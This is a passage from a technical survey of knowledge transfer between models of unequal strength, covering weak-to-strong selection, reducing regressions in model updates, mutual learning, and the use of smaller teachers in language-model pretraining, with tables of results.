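Theory also suggests that the weaker model's calibration matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the errors of a strong classifier trained on a weak model's outputs. It concludes that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the strong model shouldn't train for too long because it would overfit to those outputs. When a weak teacher is overconfident, the labelled rule is safer because it ignores the probability that the teacher gives to a wrong class. Before any transfer, a small labelled set could also show whether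 a teacher is overconfident.

### Selecting by what the student knows

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) based the choice of where to distill on the student alone. The student, Qwen-14B, is a 14-billion-parameter language model with general pretraining and no training on the test tasks. The teacher is a smaller language model trained on true labels for each task. Each example gives a question and a proposed answer, and the model decides whether the answer is correct.

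The method relies on P(IK), short for the probability that "I know" the answer. To train it, Lang and colleagues gave the student questions from ARC, a separate set of science questions with known answers, and recorded which ones it got right. They then fine-tuned the student to predict this from the question. On the actual task, where the student has no true labels, the method works as follows:

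1. If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer.
2. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label after a small correction. The corrected label gives a weight of 0.9 to the supervisor's label and 0.1 to an average of the labels for questions in the same batch, weighted by how similar the student's internal representations of them are.

The table gives the results with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a text, and CosmosQA has questions that require common sense. The fourth column is a control in which the student also trains on ARC but uses the supervisor's label for every question.

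| Task | Supervisor | Student, supervisor's labels only | Student, with ARC but no selection | Student, selective | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.80% | 88.10% | 89.98% | 90.60% | 93.40% |
| BoolQ | 78.92% | 80.85% | 82.56% | 83.39% | 89.91% |
| CosmosQA | 79.13% | 81.37% | 82.27% | 83.85% | 89.72% |

The selective method was about 2.5 points better on every task than training on the supervisor's labels alone. The control shows that the extra training on ARC can explain 1.9 of those points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. Choosing and correcting the labels added only 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 points. With GPT-2, a much weaker supervisor, the selective method beat the supervisor's labels alone by 2.8 to 5.4 points, but Lang and colleagues ran the control only with the stronger supervisor.

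Unlike data partitioning, this method never checks whether the supervisor is more reliable than the student on a given question. It uses the supervisor's label whenever the student is unsure, even if the supervisor is guessing, and keeps the student's answer otherwise, even if the supervisor has better information. The improvement from selection shows that some of the supervisor's labels were harmful, but not that the student learned anything new from the rest. To test whether it did, one could train another student on only its own confident answers and compare the two students.

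P(IK) can also be wrong, especially on tasks unlike those used to train it. Lang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a question the student can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | P(IK) trained on the same task | P(IK) trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.14% | 89.34% |
| CosmosQA | 88.01% | 79.92% |
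| BoolQ | 85.08% | 79.02% |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 73.43% | 63.55% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.27% | 47.73% |

Lang and colleagues describe this as decent generalization, which is fair for the first three tasks. But on GSM8K the score was slightly worse than guessing, and even training on GSM8K itself only raised it to 69%. The method had the most trouble recognising what the student knows on Winogrande and GSM8K, the two tasks where the student made the most mistakes. Lang and colleagues didn't test the full method on either.

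## Keeping an old model's correct answers in its replacement

When a company replaces a model with a more accurate one, the new model usually fails on some inputs that the old one handled. These failures are called regressions. Papers on model updates also call them negative flips, but they are positive flips if the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student. The company wants to keep the old model's correct answers without losing the new model's improvements.

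Users notice regressions because they see individual answers, not averages. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo collection software, where an update that mislabels photos the old version labelled correctly feels like a step backward even if the total number of errors has fallen. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, add that people build a mental model of what a system can do and have to revise it after every update. Regressions can also break programs that use a model's output. In a small manual test of several Claude models in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), one version wrote JavaScript instead of Python and another wrapped its output in metadata.

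Yan and colleagues found regressions in every ImageNet upgrade they measured. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused regressions on 3% of the validation images. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 69.76% to 74.15%, but 4.89% of images regressed. Since accuracy still rose by 4.39 points, the ResNet-50 must have corrected 9.28% of images, about two for every one that regressed.

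### Focal distillation

To reduce regressions, Yan and colleagues trained the new network on the true labels and on the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old network got right. They call this focal distillation. For an image with true class $y$, new logits $z_{\text{new}}$ and old logits $z_{\text{old}}$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma_y(z_{\text{new}}) + (\alpha + \beta c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

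where $c$ is 1 if the old network is right about the image and 0 otherwise. Their usual setting was $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, which gives the old network's outputs a weight of 6 on images it got right and 1 on the rest. A version with the KL divergence worked about as well, but only at a high temperature, such as 100. On ImageNet the new network starts from random parameters, so it has no earlier abilities to forget.

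The simplest test used two ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting parameters. The old model was 69.76% accurate. The table shows how the weights affected the new model.

| Weight where old network is right | Weight where old network is wrong | New network's accuracy | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.71% | 6.44% |
| 1 | 0 | 68.48% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 1 (ordinary distillation) | 68.88% | 3.90% |
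| 2 | 1 | 69.41% | 2.75% |
| 6 | 1 | 69.53% | 2.35% |
| 21 | 1 | 66.45% | 6.94% |

Copying the old network only where it was right worked worse than copying it everywhere. Yan and colleagues argue that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can reproduce the correct answers. Copying it everywhere with extra weight on the correct answers worked better still, although part of that benefit may come from giving the old network more weight overall. A run with a weight of 6 on every image would have separated the two effects.

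Knowing which images the old network got right was much less useful than having its outputs. When Yan and colleagues doubled the weight of the true labels on those images, regressions fell only to 5.72%.

### What it costs in accuracy

The next table compares ordinary training with focal distillation for four updates. Corrections are images that only the new network gets right. Their figures are calculated from the accuracies and the regression rate.

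| Update | Training | New network's accuracy | Regressions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to another ResNet-18 | ordinary | 69.71% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| | focal | 69.53% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | ordinary | 74.15% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| | focal | 73.47% | 2.92% | 6.63% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | ordinary | 77.14% | 4.03% | 11.41% |
| | focal | 76.17% | 2.56% | 8.97% |
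| ResNet-18 trained on half the data to ResNet-50 trained on all of it | ordinary | 76.19% | 3.56% | 15.09% |
| | focal | 72.10% | 2.44% | 10.23% |

Focal distillation made the new network more like the old one in general, so the new network also corrected fewer of the old one's mistakes. In the first three updates, this lowered accuracy by less than one point. In the last update, where the new network could improve most on the old one, focal distillation lowered accuracy by about four points while preventing regressions on 1.1% of images.

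In the first update, the old network had no ability that its training recipe couldn't produce again. Chance explains the images that only it got right. Focal distillation preserved many of those correct answers. Preserving them is useful to someone who relies on them, but it doesn't show that the old network had any special expertise.

### Why ensembles regress less

Yan and colleagues also reduced regressions without training against the old model. They trained two separate ensembles of 16 ResNet-18s and averaged the logits within each. When one ensemble replaced the other, 1.70% of images regressed, compared with 6.44% when one single network replaced another.

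The ensembles were about four points more accurate than single networks, which by itself reduces regressions. To account for this, Yan and colleagues divided each regression rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. This relative rate was 30.5% for single networks, 11.1% with focal distillation and 8.9% for ensembles, so higher accuracy explains only a small part of the improvement.

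Averaging reduces regressions because it cancels out much of the random variation between training runs. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of getting a certain image right. When one run replaces another, the chance of a regression is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A majority vote of 15 independent runs is wrong only about 0.4% of the time, so replacing one such group with another almost never causes a regression on this image. *ELODI* (2022) describes the same effect in logits, which differ less between two ensembles than between two single networks. Replacing one very large ensemble with another of the same design causes almost no regressions.

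This gives a rough estimate of how many regressions are random. For the upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ensembles reduced regressions by about two-thirds, from 4.89% to 1.64%. That is no more than the 1.70% between two ensembles of the same design, where every regression is due to chance. As a share of the regressions expected if errors were independent, it is slightly higher (10.0% compared with 8.9%). So there is little sign that ResNet-18 reliably recognised many images that ResNet-50 did not.

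Other updates cause regressions that averaging can't remove. When Yan and colleagues increased the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, 8.05% of images from the original classes regressed with single networks and 6.72% with ensembles. The new model had more classes to confuse, so many of these mistakes were probably systematic. These ensembles were smaller, though, and larger ones might have removed more regressions.

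### When the old model is already in use

A company usually can't replace a model it has already deployed with an ensemble just to prepare for a later update. If only the new model is an ensemble, it can still lose answers that the old model got right by luck. Suppose each training run has only a 20% chance of getting a particular image right. If the old model got it right, a new ensemble will almost certainly get it wrong, whereas a single new model would have a 20% chance of getting it right too.

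This may be one reason adding more new models stops helping. In *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023), regressions in language tasks soon stopped falling as the ensemble of new models grew, and remained well above those of a method that combines the old and new models' outputs. The paper attributes the remaining regressions to real differences between the models, but luck in the old model's single training run would have the same effect.

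Running many models takes a lot of compute, but a single model can provide much of the benefit. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) selects the most typical of several new models, the one with the lowest average regression rate, and reports that this reduces regressions about as much as an ensemble does. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averages the parameters of several new models into one model and reports that it works as well as an ensemble.

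### MUSCLE

Echterhoff and colleagues studied language models that developers adapt to a task by training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. When the underlying model changes, developers have to retrain the adapter, and the adapted model can regress even if the training procedure stays the same.

The MUSCLE method starts from the new model's adapter and continues training it on the task's data. At each token, the training target is the new model's original distribution if the model in training predicts the correct next token, and the old model's distribution if it doesn't. Unlike data partitioning, which chooses the more reliable of two models, MUSCLE uses the old model's distribution whenever the current prediction is wrong, even if the old model is wrong too.

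The table shows results for three updates, with regressions given as a share of all questions. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Update and task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | With MUSCLE | Regressions | With MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.74% | 72.91% | 79.53% | 10.27% | 6.10% |
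| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 24.45% | 33.09% | 36.66% | 8.49% | 7.58% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.76% | 78.02% | 77.86% | 3.09% | 3.33% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 30.02% | 48.18% | 50.68% | 5.88% | 4.17% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.41% | 30.02% | 26.99% | 2.01% | 1.97% |

The 41% reduction for Llama on HellaSwag is the largest in the paper, but accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, and a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to regress. Yan and colleagues account for this by dividing the regression rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. By that measure, regressions fell from about 52% to 41%, a reduction of only about a fifth. The method helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate. With Phi 1, which solved almost none of the mathematics problems, the method lowered accuracy by three points and prevented almost no regressions.

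Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both models, but a second round of training on the task may also have helped. They compared six versions of the loss for Llama on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but this can't separate the two explanations because all six used the old model. As with focal distillation, using the old model only where it was right worked worse than using it everywhere, reducing regressions by 2.3 points instead of 3.0. MUSCLE's own rule reduced them by 4.0.

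### Regressions in recent language models

Regressions are still common between successive language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the new versions got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions the old versions had answered correctly, or 7% to 12% of all questions. Gemma 2 lost a quarter of Gemma 1.1's correct answers despite being 14 points more accurate. The rate depends heavily on the task. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost 29.3% of correct answers on MMLU-Pro but only 2.6% on GSM8K.

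Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of questions that regress for this reason. If a model that doesn't know the answer picks one of $k$ options at random, the share is

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{acc}(\text{old})}{k-1}\,\big(1-\mathrm{acc}(\text{new})\big)$$

After the Qwen update, 12.2% of MMLU-Pro questions regressed. With ten options per question, guessing explains regressions on about 3.7% of questions, less than a third of the total.

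In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) checked for chance differently, by sampling ten answers per question from each model on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen3 was reliably worse than Qwen2.5 on 12.7% of them, although it was 2.8 points more accurate overall. Llama 3.1 was reliably worse than Llama 3 on 10.3% by one of the paper's counts and 13.5% by another. The Llama figures are probably too high, because a difference of two answers in ten counted as reliable. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers from it will differ by at least two about half the time. For Qwen, shuffling the version labels also produced at least as many deteriorations as Cacioli observed. However, the median size of Qwen's reliable changes, in either direction, was nine answers in ten, which is far too large to be sampling noise.

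Commercial models regress as well. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive versions to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, always with the same instructions. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash caused regressions on 2.3% of query–passage pairs, while replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini caused them on 28.0%. (The paper describes the latter as a share of the old model's correct judgements, but that would be too few to account for the 20-point fall in accuracy.)

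GPT-5 mini's regression rate was only 11.5% when the instructions broke the task into specific questions, so the second figure doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to judge relevance. Harmon and colleagues likewise note that their measure can count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but no longer expresses it in response to a given prompt. In such cases, rewriting the prompt might restore the answers without training.

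Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the inputs on which the new one seems most likely to regress. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of inputs on three combinations of update and task. It worked best on a set of 164 programming problems, where it repaired 29% of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three problems. In the other two cases, selecting inputs with signals that compared the two models repaired a similar share, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly because the old model got some problems wrong that the new one had solved. Sheng and Lu chose these signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment would probably do worse.

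### Fewer regressions without higher accuracy

Roth and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the student becomes more accurate. A method for reducing regressions can succeed even if accuracy falls slightly. Focal distillation between two ResNet-18s lowered accuracy by 0.18 points compared with ordinary training, but removed 64% of the regressions. A lower regression rate is therefore not evidence that the new model is better overall.

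Reducing regressions can't be the only goal, because an exact copy of the old model would have none. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a formulation from earlier research in which training improves the new model while limiting its regression rate to a fixed maximum, which can be zero. The right limit depends on how harmful a new mistake is compared with an old one left uncorrected.

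When both models are wrong, Echterhoff and colleagues would also rather the new model repeated the old model's mistake than made a different one, because users may already have learned to work around the old one.

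## Mutual learning between models of unequal size

In mutual learning, or co-distillation, two or more models train at the same time, and each uses the others' outputs as targets. Every model is therefore both a teacher and a student, whereas the teacher stays fixed in the transfers described so far. A weaker model can plausibly gain from a stronger partner. It is less clear whether the stronger model also gains, and whether any such gain comes from the weaker model's knowledge.

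### Two untrained networks

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, trained pairs of image networks from random starting parameters. Each network learned from the true labels and from the other's current output. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two output distributions and $y$ is the true class, the losses for one image are

$$L_1 = -\log p_1(y) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)$$

$$L_2 = -\log p_2(y) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$$

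Both networks see the same batch of images at every step, and they update one after the other:

1. Both networks compute their outputs for the batch.
2. The first network changes its parameters to reduce $L_1$, with $p_2$ as a fixed target.
3. The first network computes its outputs again.
4. The second network changes its parameters to reduce $L_2$, with the new $p_1$ as its target, and then computes its own outputs again.

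The labels keep the two networks from reinforcing each other's mistakes at the start, when both are untrained. The label and the partner have equal weight in the loss, which corresponds to a teacher weight of 0.5, so the combined target never favours a wrong class over a correct label. Both networks soon predict the right class for the training images. They still give different probabilities to the other classes because they started from different parameters, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the networks learn from each other through these differences.

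The table gives results on CIFAR-100. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, MobileNet has 3.3 million and ResNet-32 has 0.5 million. Gains are in percentage points over the same network trained alone.

| First network | Accuracy alone | Partner | Accuracy alone | First network's gain | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 78.69% | WRN-28-10 | 78.69% | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| WRN-28-10 | 78.69% | MobileNet | 73.65% | 1.59 | 3.74 |
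| WRN-28-10 | 78.69% | ResNet-32 | 68.99% | 0.27 | 1.74 |
| MobileNet | 73.65% | MobileNet | 73.65% | 2.56 | 2.45 |
| MobileNet | 73.65% | ResNet-32 | 68.99% | 2.48 | 2.11 |

The larger network improved in every pair. WRN-28-10 gained as much from MobileNet, which was five points less accurate, as from a second WRN-28-10. Its gain of 0.27 points with ResNet-32 could be due to chance, because even two identical networks trained together finished up to 0.44 points apart. On the easier CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 gained 0.74 points with ResNet-32, 0.72 with MobileNet and 0.65 with a second WRN-28-10.

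If WRN-28-10 improved by learning what its partner knew, we would expect the partner's accuracy to have mattered more. MobileNet's different design may have made up for its lower accuracy, but regularization is a simpler explanation. Mutual learning made the outputs much less confident. ResNet-32's outputs on the training images had an average entropy of 1.71 after mutual learning, compared with 0.26 after training alone. The networks fitted the training images perfectly with or without a partner, but when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to a MobileNet's parameters, its loss rose much less if it had trained with a partner. Networks that tolerate such noise often do better on new data.

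Zhang and colleagues think that a partner does more than blind smoothing, because it raises the probabilities of plausible classes in particular. They tested this on Market-1501, a benchmark for finding photographs of the same person taken by different cameras. Mutual learning raised a MobileNet's score from 50.15% to 54.71%, while an existing regularization method, Entropy-SGD, raised it only to 50.94%. A test that replaced the partner's predictions with uniform targets would settle the question, but this comparison doesn't, because Entropy-SGD favors parameters that tolerate noise and doesn't smooth the outputs directly.

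### An overfitted teacher

Mutual learning also appeared to beat ordinary distillation. ResNet-32 reached 69.48% accuracy with a pretrained WRN-28-10 as its teacher and 70.73% when the two trained together. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the large network became a better teacher by interacting with its student.

Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, found a simpler explanation. They repeated the experiment with a WRN-28-10 that classified nearly 100% of its training images correctly, and got the same 69.5%. With a different saved version of the teacher, ordinary distillation reached 70.7%, as good as mutual learning. A teacher that has memorised the training images puts almost all its probability on the true class, so its outputs add little to the labels. A partner that is still learning avoids this problem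 for much of the training, and a well-chosen fixed teacher can avoid it too.

### Co-distillation at large scale

Anil and colleagues mainly wanted to speed up training. Large training runs split each batch among many processors, which must combine their results at every step, and adding processors beyond some number no longer helps. For a language model trained on web text, that number was 128 graphics processors; with 256, training needed just as many steps. So Anil and colleagues used the second 128 to train another copy of the model, and let the two copies learn from each other.

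The two groups rarely need to communicate. Each occasionally loads a saved version of the other's model and uses it to compute the partner's outputs. A saved version could be 50 steps old without slowing the learning, and longer delays slowed it only slightly. The term that rewards matching the partner is left off at first, because the outputs of an almost untrained partner contain little useful information and early agreement would make the copies too similar.

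The pair of models reached the single model's lowest validation error in half as many steps, and their error then fell further. On ImageNet, co-distillation reached 75% accuracy after 5,250 steps instead of 7,250.

These experiments are better evidence of knowledge transfer than the CIFAR results. Anil and colleagues ran the replacement test with a uniform distribution and with the overall token frequencies, and neither helped nearly as much as a real partner. The two copies normally trained on different parts of the text. When both had to train on the same text, they did only slightly better than a single model, so most of the benefit depended on each copy having learned from text that the other hadn't been trained on. Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on the same images 200 times over, so they had much less knowledge of this kind to exchange.

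Co-distillation also made training more reproducible. On an ad-click prediction task, the predictions of two separately trained networks differed by 0.029 on average. When each network had trained with a partner, the difference fell by about 35% to 0.019, slightly less than the 0.022 between two ensembles of two networks each. Ensembles reduce regressions in a similar way, but with co-distillation only one network has to run after training.

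Both 2018 papers are now mainly of historical interest, and Anil and colleagues' language model was a recurrent network with just two layers. In *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020) later found that a pair of ResNet-50s could match the accuracy of standard training on ImageNet, about 76.1%, with up to 1,000 times less communication. They had to reduce weight decay to zero during training, because co-distillation was already regularizing the networks and constant weight decay made them underfit. A partner can therefore both pass on knowledge and regularize, and a higher accuracy doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

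### Language models with different strengths

In newer research, language models with different strengths teach each other. Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Tutor*, prepared three versions of Qwen3-8B, one strongest in chemistry, one in physics and one in materials science. They trained the models in pairs on questions from both subjects. The models are equal in size, but in each subject one is weaker than the other. They take turns as the student:

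1. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. Its partner writes a short critique of each answer without revealing the solution.
3. The student reads the critique together with one of its own correct answers, if it has any, and computes new probabilities for the tokens of its original answer.
4. Training moves the student's ordinary probabilities, computed without this extra information, towards the new ones.

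The soft targets thus come from the student itself, and the partner influences them only through text.

A critique can also lead a student to abandon a correct answer. To limit this, Byeon and colleagues compare the two models in each subject before every round. A model may write critiques only if its relative shortfalls behind the better model, summed across subjects, are no more than 20%. Critiques from models that failed this check turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as critiques from models that passed. Even in the failing models' stronger subject, they did so 1.4 times as often.

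The table shows each student's score in its own strong subject, where its partner was the weaker model. The fourth column gives the score from the better of two methods that train the student alone on the same questions.

| Student's strong subject | Partner's strong subject | Before | Best training alone | With partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Physics | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Physics | Materials | 51.6% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
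| Chemistry | Materials | 56.3% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Materials | Chemistry | 65.1% | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Physics | Chemistry | 51.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Chemistry | Physics | 56.3% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

Every student scored 0.3 to 2.7 points higher with a weaker partner than alone. The chemistry student improved by about 14 points, but nearly all of that came from training on the questions, since it improved almost as much alone. Both of its partners initially scored about a third lower in chemistry, so they would probably have failed the check at first, and the student would have started by training alone. This may explain why its partners added so little.

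The larger gains suggest that criticism from a less expert model can be useful, though not necessarily because of what that model knows. Any critique gives the student another chance to notice a mistake. Critiques from a second copy of the student would be a good control for this.

Differences in size also make mutual learning harder. Projects such as *Federated Reasoning Distillation Framework with Model Learnability-Aware Data Allocation* (2026) let large and small language models learn from each other across separate data holders. According to that paper, neither kind of model can identify the examples that suit its ability to learn.

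### Two-way transfer between trained models

Jain and colleagues applied mutual learning to image models that had already finished training. Such models have existing knowledge to lose, so the method borrows the idea of data partitioning and lets only the more reliable model teach on each image. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Both models compute their probabilities for every image.
2. On each image, the model that gives the true class more probability becomes the teacher.
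3. The other model learns to match the teacher's output. This term doesn't affect the teacher's parameters.
4. Both models also learn from the true label of every image.
5. Both models update, and the next batch starts with the changed models.

Let $m = 1$ if $p_1(y) > p_2(y)$ and $m = 0$ otherwise. With the KL divergence in its usual direction, the loss for one image is

$$L = -\log p_1(y) - \log p_2(y) + m\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2) + (1-m)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)$$

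The models can switch roles during training. A small model may teach a large one about a photograph in the first epoch and learn from it about the same photograph in the tenth. No frozen copy protects what a model already knows. On images where a model is the teacher, it trains only on the true label.

Jain and colleagues trained 11 pairs of ImageNet models in this way for 20 epochs, with a very low learning rate. All 22 models improved, 19 of them by more than with one-way partitioning. The stronger model in each pair gained 0.64 points on average, compared with 0.37 under one-way partitioning, and the weaker model gained 0.90, compared with 0.60. The three models that gained more from one-way partitioning were each the stronger of their pair.

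The stronger model also gained in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. A model built on the Swin-S network improved from 51.33% to 51.77% on a standard measure of overlap when it trained with a model built on the smaller Swin-T, which started at 47.7%.

### How much the partner contributes

In two-way transfer, unlike one-way partitioning, the partner keeps learning, there is no frozen copy, and the loss includes the true labels. Leaving the labels out of the one-way runs gave that method its best settings, but training on labels could then explain some of two-way transfer's advantage.

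The advantage was very uneven. The table groups the 22 results by model and gives the average gains in percentage points.

| Models | Results | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 4 | 0.77 | 1.48 |
| ViT-B, ViT-S and ViT-T | 6 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| All others | 12 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Further training on labels is an especially plausible explanation for the gains of the models that benefited most. DINOv2 learned its features without labels, so it may still have had much to learn from the ImageNet labels. It gained between 1.38 and 1.59 points with each of its four partners, although their accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 84.3%. The three ViTs were the only models that trained with data augmentation (random changes to the images) and a gradually falling learning rate, both of which can improve a network trained without a partner. For all other models, the average advantage was only 0.09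 points.

ViT-B's result supports the same conclusion. After training with ViT-T, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters, it reached 80.54% in the first run, while an ensemble of the two original models reached 80.27%. The ensemble is sometimes wrong where one of its models is right, so it isn't a strict upper limit on what the two could learn from each other. But none of the other 21 models beat its pair's ensemble, so ViT-B probably learned something from the labels that neither original model had learned. Training ViT-B alone with the same labels, augmentation and learning rate would show how much, but Jain and colleagues report no such control for any model.

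ViT-B also gained more from ViT-T (1.39 points) than from ViT-S (1.16 points), although ViT-S is 3.4 points more accurate than ViT-T. Jain and colleagues see this as a sign that smaller models can capture information that larger ones miss. The gains barely varied over three runs, so the difference is unlikely to be random. With one-way partitioning, however, ViT-B gained less from ViT-T (0.49 points) than from ViT-S (0.61 points). If ViT-T had more to teach, it should have been the better teacher there too. Another possible explanation is that ViT-B was the teacher on more images when its partner was ViT-T. It would then have learned from the labels alone more often, with less influence from its partner's output.

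The results for SWSL-ResNeXt101 are better evidence that the partner matters. It gained 0.43 points with DINOv2 but only 0.23 with PiT-B, even though PiT-B was about a point more accurate than DINOv2 and three times its size. SWSL-ResNeXt101 had the same labels and settings both times, so training on labels can't explain the difference. With one-way partitioning, the gain was also 0.20 points larger with DINOv2. This is likely because DINOv2 was trained so differently, and models trained by different methods tend to make different mistakes. But this compares one partner with another, so it doesn't show how much SWSL-ResNeXt101 would have gained without a partner.

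### Models that become more alike

Models that learn from each other's outputs should come to agree more often. Jain and colleagues checked this for ViT-S and ViT-T by sorting the validation images before and after training. The last figure in the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Exactly one right | 12.5% | 10.1% |
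| Both wrong | 16.6% | 16.8% |

The share of images that both models got right grew by about as much as the share that only one got right shrank. The pair's oracle accuracy, which is the share of images that at least one model got right, was therefore almost unchanged, at 83.4% before training and 83.2% afterwards, but each model now recognised more of the images that the other did. This is the result we would expect if the models exchanged existing knowledge, and for this pair it is evidence against the idea that the labels taught both models something new. It isn't conclusive, because further training without a partner would probably also correct some of the errors that only one model made.

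The models' internal features also became more similar. Jain and colleagues measured this with canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of one network's features that vary together with combinations of the other's. The average correlation over the 100 most correlated pairs of combinations rose from 0.677 to 0.749. Some of this increase might have occurred even if the two models had trained separately on the same labels.

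Zhang and colleagues had come to a different conclusion about two MobileNets trained from scratch. They plotted the networks' features for a dozen people in Market-1501 in two dimensions, and the plots for the two networks looked different whether or not the networks had trained together. They suggest that this difference is why partners can teach each other. The plots are weak evidence, though, because they can look different even when the features are closely related. Zhang and colleagues also forced the two networks to have similar features, and the score fell from 54.71% to 51.01%, which removed most of the benefit of having a partner. This supports the idea that differences between partners are useful, although the constraint may have done harm in other ways.

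As the two models become more similar, they can gain less from repeating the exchange. With ViT-S as the student and ViT-T as the teacher, positive flips fell from about 4.6% of the images to about 3.4%, as estimated from the accuracies. A second round would start with a quarter fewer positive flips, all of them left uncorrected by 20 epochs of training. If the two models gave identical outputs, the distillation term would be zero and they could learn only from the labels.

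A model can gain more from mutual learning when a different kind of partner joins. PiT-XS gained 0.45 points when it trained with CoaT-lite-mini, 0.48 when ResMLP-24 was added, and 0.63 when DINOv2 was added as a fourth model. DINOv2 was also the most accurate of the four, so its accuracy may have helped as much as its different training. Adding more partners of the same kind can bring no benefit. Sodhani and colleagues found that four ResNet-50s learning from each other on ImageNet ended up no more accurate than two. Their explanation is that extra partners help only if the models can learn to rely on different features of the data.

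## Smaller teachers in large-scale pretraining

In ordinary language model pretraining, the label at each position is the next token in the text. Adding a teacher's soft targets is harder to justify when the new model will be better than any its developers already have. Lu and Liu tested whether smaller or less trained models are still useful teachers in this situation, with students trained from scratch.

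### Perplexity

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that a model gives to each token that actually occurs. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/12 would have a perplexity of 12, as if it were guessing uniformly among 12 tokens. Reducing perplexity by 1% lowers the average loss by about 0.01.

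### One student and 24 teachers

The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. Its 24 teachers had the same Llama-style design in four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, and had trained on six different amounts of FineWeb-Edu, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Lu and Liu trained the student with each teacher, using the mixed loss with teacher weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, at a temperature of 1. The baseline was the same student trained on the labels alone, with the same random seed and data order.

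They measured perplexity on unseen FineWeb-Edu text (in-domain) and on 11 other collections (out-of-domain), along with accuracy on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks (downstream). The table shows each teacher's own results and how much that teacher improved the student, as a percentage of the baseline's score. A negative number means the student got worse.

| Teacher: parameters, tokens | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-domain perplexity | Downstream accuracy | Student, in-domain | Student, out-of-domain | Student, downstream |
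|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the baseline student) | 12.2 | 15.7 | 40.1% | | | |
| 0.7B, 10B | 21.2 | 39.8 | 34.9% | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B, 30B | 16.3 | 23.6 | 37.8% | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B, 100B | 13.7 | 17.8 | 38.8% | +0.4% | +3.1% | +0.7% |
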